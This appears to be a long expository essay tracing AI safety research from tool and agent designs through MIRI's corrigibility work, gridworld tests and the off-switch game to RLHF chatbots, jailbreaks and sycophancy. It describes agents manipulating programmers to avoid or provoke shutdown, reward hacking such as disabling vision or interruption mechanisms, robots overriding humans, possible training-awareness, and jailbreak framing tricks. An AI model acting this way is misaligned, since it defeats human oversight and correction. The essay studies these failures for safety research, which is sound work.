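Tools have not disappeared, however. According to Anthropic's figures, its programming agent usually works only briefly between interruptions, which suggests that much of its use is still fairly close to advice. Programmers can still leave out the execute step, as Karnofsky pointed out, but it was a mistake to infer that they usually would.

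Drexler's forecast is harder to judge. Users do give agents bounded tasks, with budgets and permissions. But a few general models handle a wide range of those tasks, whereas his picture would suggest many specialised systems. The software around the model sets most of the limits, so they are easy to loosen.

### Scientist AI

Since 2025 the main argument for non-agentic systems has been that developers should build them, rather than that they will. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, thinks companies are racing to build agents and should build non-agentic systems first.

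Bengio and colleagues set out the alternative, Scientist AI, in 2025. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the things a system can do to the world. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three, so one can pursue intelligence while restricting the other two. Scientist AI's basic output is the probability that a statement is true, given a question and its context. In principle only one value is correct, so the system can't choose an answer for the effects it would have. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which searches for the action that maximises some quantity, Scientist AI only estimates what would happen, and separate code has to do any searching.

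The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The machine should weigh every plausible theory instead of trusting the best one, so the probability that an action causes harm is

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Each theory's weight, P(theory | data), is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data.

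Suppose an agent at the hospital proposes to switch patients to a cheaper drug. Given the data, there is a 90% chance that the two drugs are equivalent and the switch is harmless, and a 10% chance that they aren't, in which case the switch has a 20% chance of causing a serious reaction. The probability of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, but a system that simply assumed the drugs were equivalent, because that was more likely, would have reported zero.

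A safety check, or *guardrail*, can use that number. The version that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 divides the odds of harm if the system goes ahead by the odds if it abstains. If the risk of a serious reaction is 0.5% without the switch, going ahead multiplies the odds by about four. The guardrail blocks the switch if the logarithm of that ratio, about 1.4 here, exceeds a threshold that people have set.

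The 2026 paper also changes what the system learns from. Before training, a process called *contextualisation* would rewrite most text as a record of who said what. A supplier's web page that reads "in stock" would become "the supplier's page stated on 3 March that the drug was in stock". The statement "the drug is in stock" would enter separately as a possible fact. An *Explainer* proposes such facts, and the predictor estimates how likely they are. If the drug is in stock, that one fact can explain the web page, an invoice and a pharmacist's email. The system is meant to treat human statements, including statements of people's goals, as evidence to explain, whereas existing language models learn to continue the text, including the goals it expresses.

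### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea. It began with US$30 million and had raised over US$35 million by August, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). Its plans include a larger research team, a Berlin office and computing capacity in Canada (*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

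The work so far is mostly theory. Contextualisation has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. LawZero has published an experiment on other organisations' language models, in which researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is a standard training technique, so the result hints that a model might be able to recognise when it is in training, and perhaps behave differently then. That possibility is a reason to want a system with no goals to hide, but the experiment did not test whether LawZero can make one. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as under construction.

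The 2025 plan also includes a quicker option of adapting an existing frontier model into a guardrail while the long-term version is in development. This is a sensible precaution, since agents are already in use. But the adapted model would start with the imitative tendencies that the long-term design is supposed to avoid, so evidence that it worked would only partly support the larger claim.

### Could a predictor become an agent?

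Gwern had warned that a sufficiently clever tool might develop dangerous plans as part of its internal planning, and began to take the idea more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, an early large language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Later researchers described such models as simulators of many characters. LawZero's answer to this version of the problem is contextualisation. If it works, the system learns that people pursue goals without learning to write as though it had goals of its own.

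Another worry is that a predictor could improve its score by making the world easier to predict. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues rely on their rule against training on the effects of published answers. The rule also bars developers from releasing several versions and keeping the one that turns out best in use, because that selects versions for their effects. Developers may still record what happened and include it in the data for a later training run. Under this rule, LawZero would have to give up comparing versions on live customers, a common and profitable practice at ordinary software companies.

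The hardest case is a goal that arises by accident inside the network. The theorem behind the 2026 paper's upper limit addresses this case:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible predictors are grouped by their training score, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

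Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to call a series of dangerous steps safe, each time consistently with its other answers. If 20 such errors were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰. But the worry about hidden goals is that the errors would share a cause, and so would not be independent. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would still be rare in each group, whatever caused its errors, and that training gives no direct reward for finding it. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) promises experiments to test the assumptions.

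Requiring explanations in plain language should also help, since a hidden plan would either show up in them or force the predictor into inconsistencies that carry a penalty. This protection is incomplete because, as Bengio and colleagues concede, a network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Their theorem also does not cover honest mistakes. A perfectly honest guardrail will still approve a dangerous drug if the data contain no sign of the danger.

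### Would anyone choose it?

Gwern's economic argument applies to Scientist AI as much as to Google Maps. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only real solution to the race, but they also want Scientist AI to be useful to people who have already chosen agents.

A tool used as a guardrail would answer one of Gwern's points fairly well. The 2012 tool needed a person to approve each action, which made that person the bottleneck. A guardrail that works at machine speed would cause much less delay. It would still block some harmless actions, so a company under pressure might raise the threshold for blocking. The case for a guardrail is strongest where someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or an insurer, can insist on it.

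Bengio and colleagues also dispute that science needs agents. Their system could predict the likely results of several experiments, and ordinary code could pick the most informative one. This would provide some of the advantage Gwern saw in an agent choosing its own data. They expect extra computing power to bring the predictor closer to the correct probabilities, making it safer as it becomes more capable. Nobody can tell how a large predictor of this kind would compare with an agent of the same cost until someone trains one.

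LawZero is also moving towards systems that act. Its July 2026 announcement says its current research is directed at "agentic extensions", which would put the predictor inside a larger system that can search and use tools, with separate code making the decisions. This might well be safer than an ordinary agent, because people could inspect the code that decides. But the 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor, and the safety of agents built around it is still an open problem.

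## The picture of an agent that pursues a goal or reward

From about 2013 to 2020, much of the technical research on AI safety was about how to make an autonomous agent safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, used mathematics to study an ideal agent that nobody could yet build. Researchers at Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities studied robots and game-playing programs that learn from reward.

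MIRI chose agents for a theoretical reason. More resources make almost any goal easier to achieve, and an agent usually cannot achieve its goal if it is switched off. A sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal would therefore have incentives to take resources from people and to resist correction. The machine-learning researchers were responding to recent progress. Reinforcement learning programs had mastered video games and Go, and machine learning was moving into self-driving cars.

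The two groups were already arguing in October 2013, when Karnofsky brought some of them together for a conversation that MIRI (2014) published. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", but that a safe system would need a different design from the start, as autopilot software does. Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher, asked whether an AI would become unsafe if it were given a visual system from Google whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with parts that only supply beliefs. He saw the danger in parts that choose actions, especially actions that rewrite the system's own code, because one error there could permanently change what the system pursues.

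Jacob Steinhardt, also from machine learning, hoped for statistical guarantees of good behaviour. Yudkowsky replied that a thousand successful draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from the same barrel, but a system that has become superintelligent is in a new situation. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone. Amodei and Steinhardt later included a milder version of it, called "distributional shift", in their own list of problems.

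### MIRI's ideal agent

MIRI announced its research agenda, with six supporting papers, in December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*). In the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every line of play. No computer can finish that search, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating, and MIRI wanted a similar description of a good agent.

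Existing theory usually treated an agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about. The theory also didn't explain how an agent could keep the same goal when its model of the world changed. For example, an agent might be told to make diamonds, with a diamond defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent came to model the world in terms of quantum physics instead, it would have to work out what counts as a diamond.

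Standard causal decision theory does badly when an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose they play one round of a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Causal reasoning holds the other player's move fixed and recommends defecting, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But the copy will always make the same move, so defecting gets each player 1 when cooperating would have gotten each 3. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a general theory that gets such cases right, including when the other player is only 98% similar.

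Two further topics concern the limits of reasoning. The first is that ordinary probability theory assumes an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but an agent may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still be unable to calculate which chute a ball will come out of. The second is that an agent that builds a more intelligent successor can't predict the successor's every move, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this trust, because a consistent formal system of sufficient power can't prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore can't fully certify a successor that reasons in the same way.

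MIRI's agenda also covers how an agent could learn what to value and how to keep it correctable. In 2016 MIRI began calling this work "agent foundations", and *Embedded Agency* (2019) reorganised it around decision theory, world-models, delegation and conflicts between an agent's parts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted results that would help whether advanced AI arrived in ten years or a hundred, although experiments on existing systems could provide little evidence of whether the work was on the right track.

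### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied correction through the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button and otherwise do its ordinary work. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

An obvious design gives the agent one utility function for when nobody presses the button and another, which rewards shutting down, for when somebody does. Suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. The agent could sacrifice 1 unit of work to cut that chance to 10%, perhaps by deceiving its programmers, or to raise it to 90%, perhaps by alarming them. Its expected utility depends on how much it gets for shutting down on command:

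| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Discourage a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

An agent that values shutdown too little manipulates people into leaving it on, while one that values it too much tries to frighten them into turning it off. In this example, the agent leaves the shutdown button alone when it values shutdown exactly as much as its ordinary work. Even then, it is indifferent to the button and has no particular reason to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

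They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways of misleading them that the definition of "deception" didn't cover. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Here they disagreed with the machine-learning researchers, several of whom soon made penalties a main line of work.

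### A robot that cleans offices

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poorly designed AI. Their list was meant for researchers who wanted to run experiments. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

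| Problem | How the robot might fail | One idea for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round | Penalise changes to the surroundings |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision | Plant a loophole and stop the robot if it uses it |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone because nobody can check every item | Learn cheap signs of what a careful inspection would find |
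| Safe exploration | It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Practise in simulation |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Detect unfamiliar conditions and ask a person |

The first two failures come from a wrong objective. The third arises when people know what they want but checking for it often is impractical. The other two can occur even if the objective is right.

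Safe exploration already had a sizable literature. Common methods of learning by trial and error choose some actions at random. A bad choice in a video game only loses points, but a bad choice by a robot helicopter can make it crash. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this approach requires them to know every danger in advance, which they probably don't for a system that runs a power grid. One alternative is to let a drone experiment freely only when it is high enough for another controller to rescue it. Another is to have the system ask a person before each risky action, although the requests may come too often or too fast for anyone to judge.

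Amodei and colleagues expected such accidents to matter more in future because reinforcement learning was improving, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and AI systems were gaining autonomy. The last of these reasons concerns how systems are deployed rather than how capable they are. They wrote that systems which only output a recommendation, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", while systems in direct control, such as those running industrial processes, could do harm that people might be unable to correct.

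MIRI moved partly in the same direction. In July 2016, it announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a second agenda, on machine learning (*New paper*, 2016). That agenda, by Taylor et al. (2016), has eight research areas and includes work on avoiding large side effects when the objective is slightly wrong.

### Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, DeepMind's Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned many of these problems into tests. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of at most ten cells by ten. In many of the tests, it loses a point for each step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The agent learns from a visible reward, while a score hidden from the agent measures what its designers want.

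The reward differs from the score in four of the eight problems: interruptions, side effects, absent supervisors and reward gaming (another name for reward hacking). In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty comes from an opponent, a changed map, dangerous exploration or a drink that makes the agent move at random.

The absent-supervisor puzzle shows how the hidden score works. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and an agent that takes it loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that, with the supervisor away, the short path earns a visible reward of 47 and the long path earns 41. The hidden score always deducts the 30 points, so it is 17 for the short path and 41 for the long one.

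Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each puzzle. Both took the short path when the supervisor was away. In a boat race with points for crossing arrows, both went back and forth over the arrows instead of completing laps. In a garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered, both learned to put a bucket over the agent's head, which made every plant look watered. A2C also learned to disable an interruption mechanism. Rainbow ignored the mechanism, as theory had predicted. Its learning rule estimates the value of the best available behaviour regardless of interruptions.

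Both algorithms also did poorly on the robustness puzzles. After learning to cross a lake of lava, they were tested on a map where the bridge had moved by one cell. Their average scores were −72.5 and −78.5, and they sometimes ran straight into the lava. On an island where water destroys the robot, both learned to reach the goal but entered the water more than 100 times while learning.

One might object that the hidden scores are unfair, because nothing in the visible reward distinguishes the bucket from an ingenious solution such as a sprinkler. Leike and colleagues accept that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot solve these puzzles, and say they designed them that way on purpose because real designers also leave things out. The results therefore show less about those two algorithms than about the dangers of maximising whatever reward the designer wrote down.

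The format also influenced which problems people could test. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight, interpretability and interactions among several agents because these were harder to build as gridworlds, not because they thought them unimportant. The puzzles are still used, though they were made for earlier systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits them with language models, as does *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications*, which describes each grid to the model in words without mentioning safety.

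### A penalty for side effects

A designer can't list every object, such as a vase, that a robot should avoid breaking. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot for any change to its surroundings, but a robot that compares a room with its original state would also resist changes made by other people. The robot could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot holding a heavy box.

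Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed measuring changes in what the agent is *able* to achieve. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve many different goals will therefore tend to preserve the vase, even if none of those goals is the one its designers forgot to specify. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the adjusted reward for taking action *a* in state *s* as

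*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − (λ / *n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

*R* is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and the sum runs over *n* auxiliary goals. *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty is λ times the average change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

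Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by a quick route, which earns a reward of 10 but knocks over a shelf of glassware, or by a slow route, which earns 8. Each route counts as one action. The quick route changes the robot's ability to achieve three auxiliary goals by 12, 6 and 0, an average of 6, while the slow route changes each by 1. Subtracting λ times the average change gives adjusted rewards of 10 − 6λ and 8 − λ, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The robot takes the quick route if λ is below 0.4, the slow route if λ is between 0.4 and 8, and does nothing if λ is above 8.

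The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to the escape. The comparison with doing nothing also restarts at each step. Otherwise a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, to restore what would have happened if it had done nothing.

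In the 2019 paper, the full method passed all five gridworld tests with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. It used a perfect model of the world to look nine steps ahead. A simpler version without that model failed the test in which an agent could disable its off switch. If the first step of staying on is worth 1 and each later step is worth 0.996 of the one before, staying on forever is worth 250. Disabling the switch immediately secures 250, and waiting one step before disabling it secures 249. The simpler version compared only these two options, so its penalty, before scaling, was 1 when it should have been close to 250.

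The 2020 paper moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, and used a single, automatically generated auxiliary goal. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent with the penalty earned 11% more reward than one without it and caused 61% fewer side effects. In another task, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects, and it stopped moving when λ was set too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

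These results partly answer MIRI's objection to penalties, because this penalty discouraged many side effects that nobody had named. But MIRI was worried about agents that could search elaborately for harms the penalty doesn't measure, and the agents in these experiments weren't capable of that. An agent also has to learn to respond to the penalty before the method restrains it, so it can still break things during training.

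### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't.

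- Acting immediately is worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −10) = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to the human is worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the human will stop the robot only if the action is bad. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which the action's value is random and only the human learns it.

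The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*. This is less than the 4 from acting immediately once *e* exceeds 0.3, so the robot then does better by its own objective if it bypasses the human. Sometimes it should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

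A robot that is certain of an action's value also has no incentive to defer. If it is certain the action is worth +10, it expects 10 from acting and 10 from deferring to a perfect human. If the human errs 1% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.9. In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good would therefore override a human who errs 2% of the time. That may be sensible if its confidence is justified, but a badly mistaken robot with the same confidence would also override the human.

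Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

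The game is a small example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. A human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to learn about it from the human's behaviour.

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that uncertainty about utility would not make an agent correctable. If programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it uncertain only about how, it may investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the possibilities the robot considers include what the human wants. The safety of an assistance game therefore depends on whether its designers have allowed for the right possibilities, so some of the difficulty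 of writing a correct objective remains.

### Why conversation could wait

An agent that can only move in four directions on a grid can't lie to anyone or flatter them, so researchers who worked with such agents had little occasion to study dialogue, honesty or persuasion.

Amodei and colleagues focused on agents because they expected systems that only make recommendations to do limited harm. They briefly mention that language models might confidently produce offensive text, and they use speech recognition as an example of distributional shift. Their judgment was reasonable for the speech systems of 2016, since users could often spot the mistakes. It is less reasonable for a system that can mislead its reader, a danger that oracle researchers had taken seriously years earlier.

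MIRI did worry about deception, which it saw as a consequence of an agent's goals. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with no incentive to deceive, which would make it much less important to study the lies themselves. They also thought that people could safely leave work on language and vision to later machines. A capable automated engineer could improve both even if its own command of language was poor at first, and most agents would have reasons to improve their own abilities. On this view, a capable agent could acquire language later, so MIRI had little reason to study systems whose main ability was language.

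## The chatbot picture: a language model that talks to people

Researchers who worked on agents had expected that systems that only speak or recommend would do little harm. Kenton and colleagues, at DeepMind, challenged that belief in March 2021. They observed that most writing on alignment assumed a delegate, a system that acts on a person's behalf, usually in the physical world. But a system that only writes text can still deceive or manipulate people, or give them dangerous advice.

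Kenton and colleagues turned to such systems partly for practical reasons of timing and demand. GPT-3 had just shown how fast language models were improving, and companies can release software faster than they can ship robots. They built on earlier research on oracles but dropped its assumption of human-level intelligence or better, so they could study models that already existed.

"Alignment of Language Agents" focuses on four failures. A chatbot *deceives* someone if the person takes its output to mean something false and responds in a way that benefits the chatbot, for example by giving a false reassurance a higher rating. The benefit could also be a better score on its training objective. The definition doesn't require intent, but it does require a benefit, so a wrong date that gains the chatbot nothing is just an error. *Manipulation* also benefits the chatbot, but works by bypassing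 the person's reasoning, distorting their beliefs or emotions, or putting them under pressure. *Harmful content* includes discriminatory text and bad advice. When doctors tried GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients, it answered a question about suicide by encouraging it. The fourth failure, *objective gaming*, is the reward hacking already familiar from agents.

Safety research on chatbots mostly left out side effects. Kenton and colleagues mention penalties for them. For a robot on a grid, it is easy to define how an action affects the robot's ability to do future tasks, but they could not see how to measure the same effect for a chatbot's conversation.

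### Helpful, honest and harmless

In December 2021 the AI company Anthropic proposed a research programme built around chatbots. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) argued that the lack of a general-purpose, highly capable AI to test had once been a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, but that large language models had removed that excuse.

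"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, including about its own abilities, and its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory text, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. These aims can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help hurting someone else.

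MIRI had looked for principles that would hold for any sufficiently capable agent. Askell and colleagues agreed that extremely capable AI might pose a different kind of problem, but they wanted to align existing models first, then study what changed as models improved. If they kept failing, they would at least learn which problems were hardest and have a persuasive argument for caution.

### From backflips to conversation

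The main method for making chatbots helpful came from research on agents. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody could write a good reward, such as scrambling an egg. People who can't define a good performance can often recognise one, so the method learns the reward from their choices:

1. An agent acts, and the software records short clips of its behaviour.
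2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to give clips scores that predict people's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn higher scores, while people continue to compare new clips.

If the reward model gives clips *A* and *B* total scores of *r*(*A*) and *r*(*B*), its predicted probability that a person prefers *A* is

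P(*A* preferred to *B*) = e^*r*(*A*) / (e^*r*(*A*) + e^*r*(*B*)).

The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the scores, as a predicted chess result depends on the gap between the players' ratings. Training minimises the *loss*, which for each comparison is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If a reward model scores two chatbot replies at 2 and 1, it gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first reply and 1.31 if they choose the second, so surprising choices change the model most.

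A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons did nearly as well as the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations by human experts to give the agent a better start.

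Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an earlier language model from OpenAI. They thought people would need language to explain complicated goals to AI. They trained the model on 5,000 human comparisons to continue a text in a requested style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

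A language model that pursues a learned score without restraint can drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a prompt *x* and reply *y*, the full reward is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)],

where ρ is the original model's probability of giving that reply, π is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model flatters a user one-tenth as often as it gives a candid reply, and the reward model scores the flattery 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained model would still flatter only about a quarter as often as it is candid. With β at 0.1, it would flatter about 2,200 times as often. A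 small bias in the reward model can therefore have a large effect if the penalty is weak.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise articles, and these mostly copied whole sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and some of the people comparing summaries seem to have looked for copied text as a quick check of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labellers more closely. People preferred their model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. But Kenton and colleagues noted that, in the same experiments, people's own ratings of the summaries fell when training pushed the score too high.

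InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, applied the method to almost any written request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write model answers and to rank alternative replies for training the reward model. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred the output of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. In tasks where a reply should use only the text supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

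Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this work did not address the problems specific to superhuman systems, but it let them find out quickly what worked. They also noted that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of contractors. These contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, followed OpenAI's instructions, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

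### Refusals and the ways around them

Ouyang and colleagues thought that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. They had put helpfulness first in training, partly because harm depends on context. For example, toxic text is harmful in a customer-service chat but useful for training a filter to detect it.

Teaching models to refuse became a central task. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported promising results but raised the concern that such training might align models only "on the surface". Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, made that concern concrete. For example, a user might put the request inside a story or spread it over several harmless-looking messages.

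Developers now also put separate filters around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that judge each reply in the context of the conversation, since a reply may look harmless in isolation. A check that uses little compute runs first and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. Other checks read the model's internal activity. The system gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and used little enough compute to be practical in a public product. This approach resembles containment more than alignment, since it limits the damage from a model that might still misbehave. It is a separate question whether refusals hold up once a model can act.

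Early work on toxicity mostly measured offensive language. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and no fewer without that request. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

Polite text can also do harm. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models thousands of statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. Among replies that clearly took a position, an average of 47% endorsed the act, and a filter for insults would miss most of these endorsements.

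### Confident mistakes

InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few questions with false premises.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general explanation. Some false statements arise because a model can't distinguish them from facts, and they persist because training and tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model should always guess. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change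 the scoring of the most influential existing tests, because adding a few new honesty tests would leave the main incentive in place.

### Flattery and vulnerable users

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily *sycophancy*. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, a model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

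One explanation is that people reward agreement when they compare replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found some support for this in Anthropic's preference data, which somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, though the reward model trained on such data also favoured truth. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta re-examined Anthropic's data, along with two other collections, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They separated agreement with sound claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection designed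 to capture diverse values in five countries.

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But for false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So human feedback doesn't necessarily train models to flatter, and much may depend on who gives the feedback and what they think their task is. Personalisation had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A developer could therefore train a fairly candid model and later make it more sycophantic by adding a memory feature.

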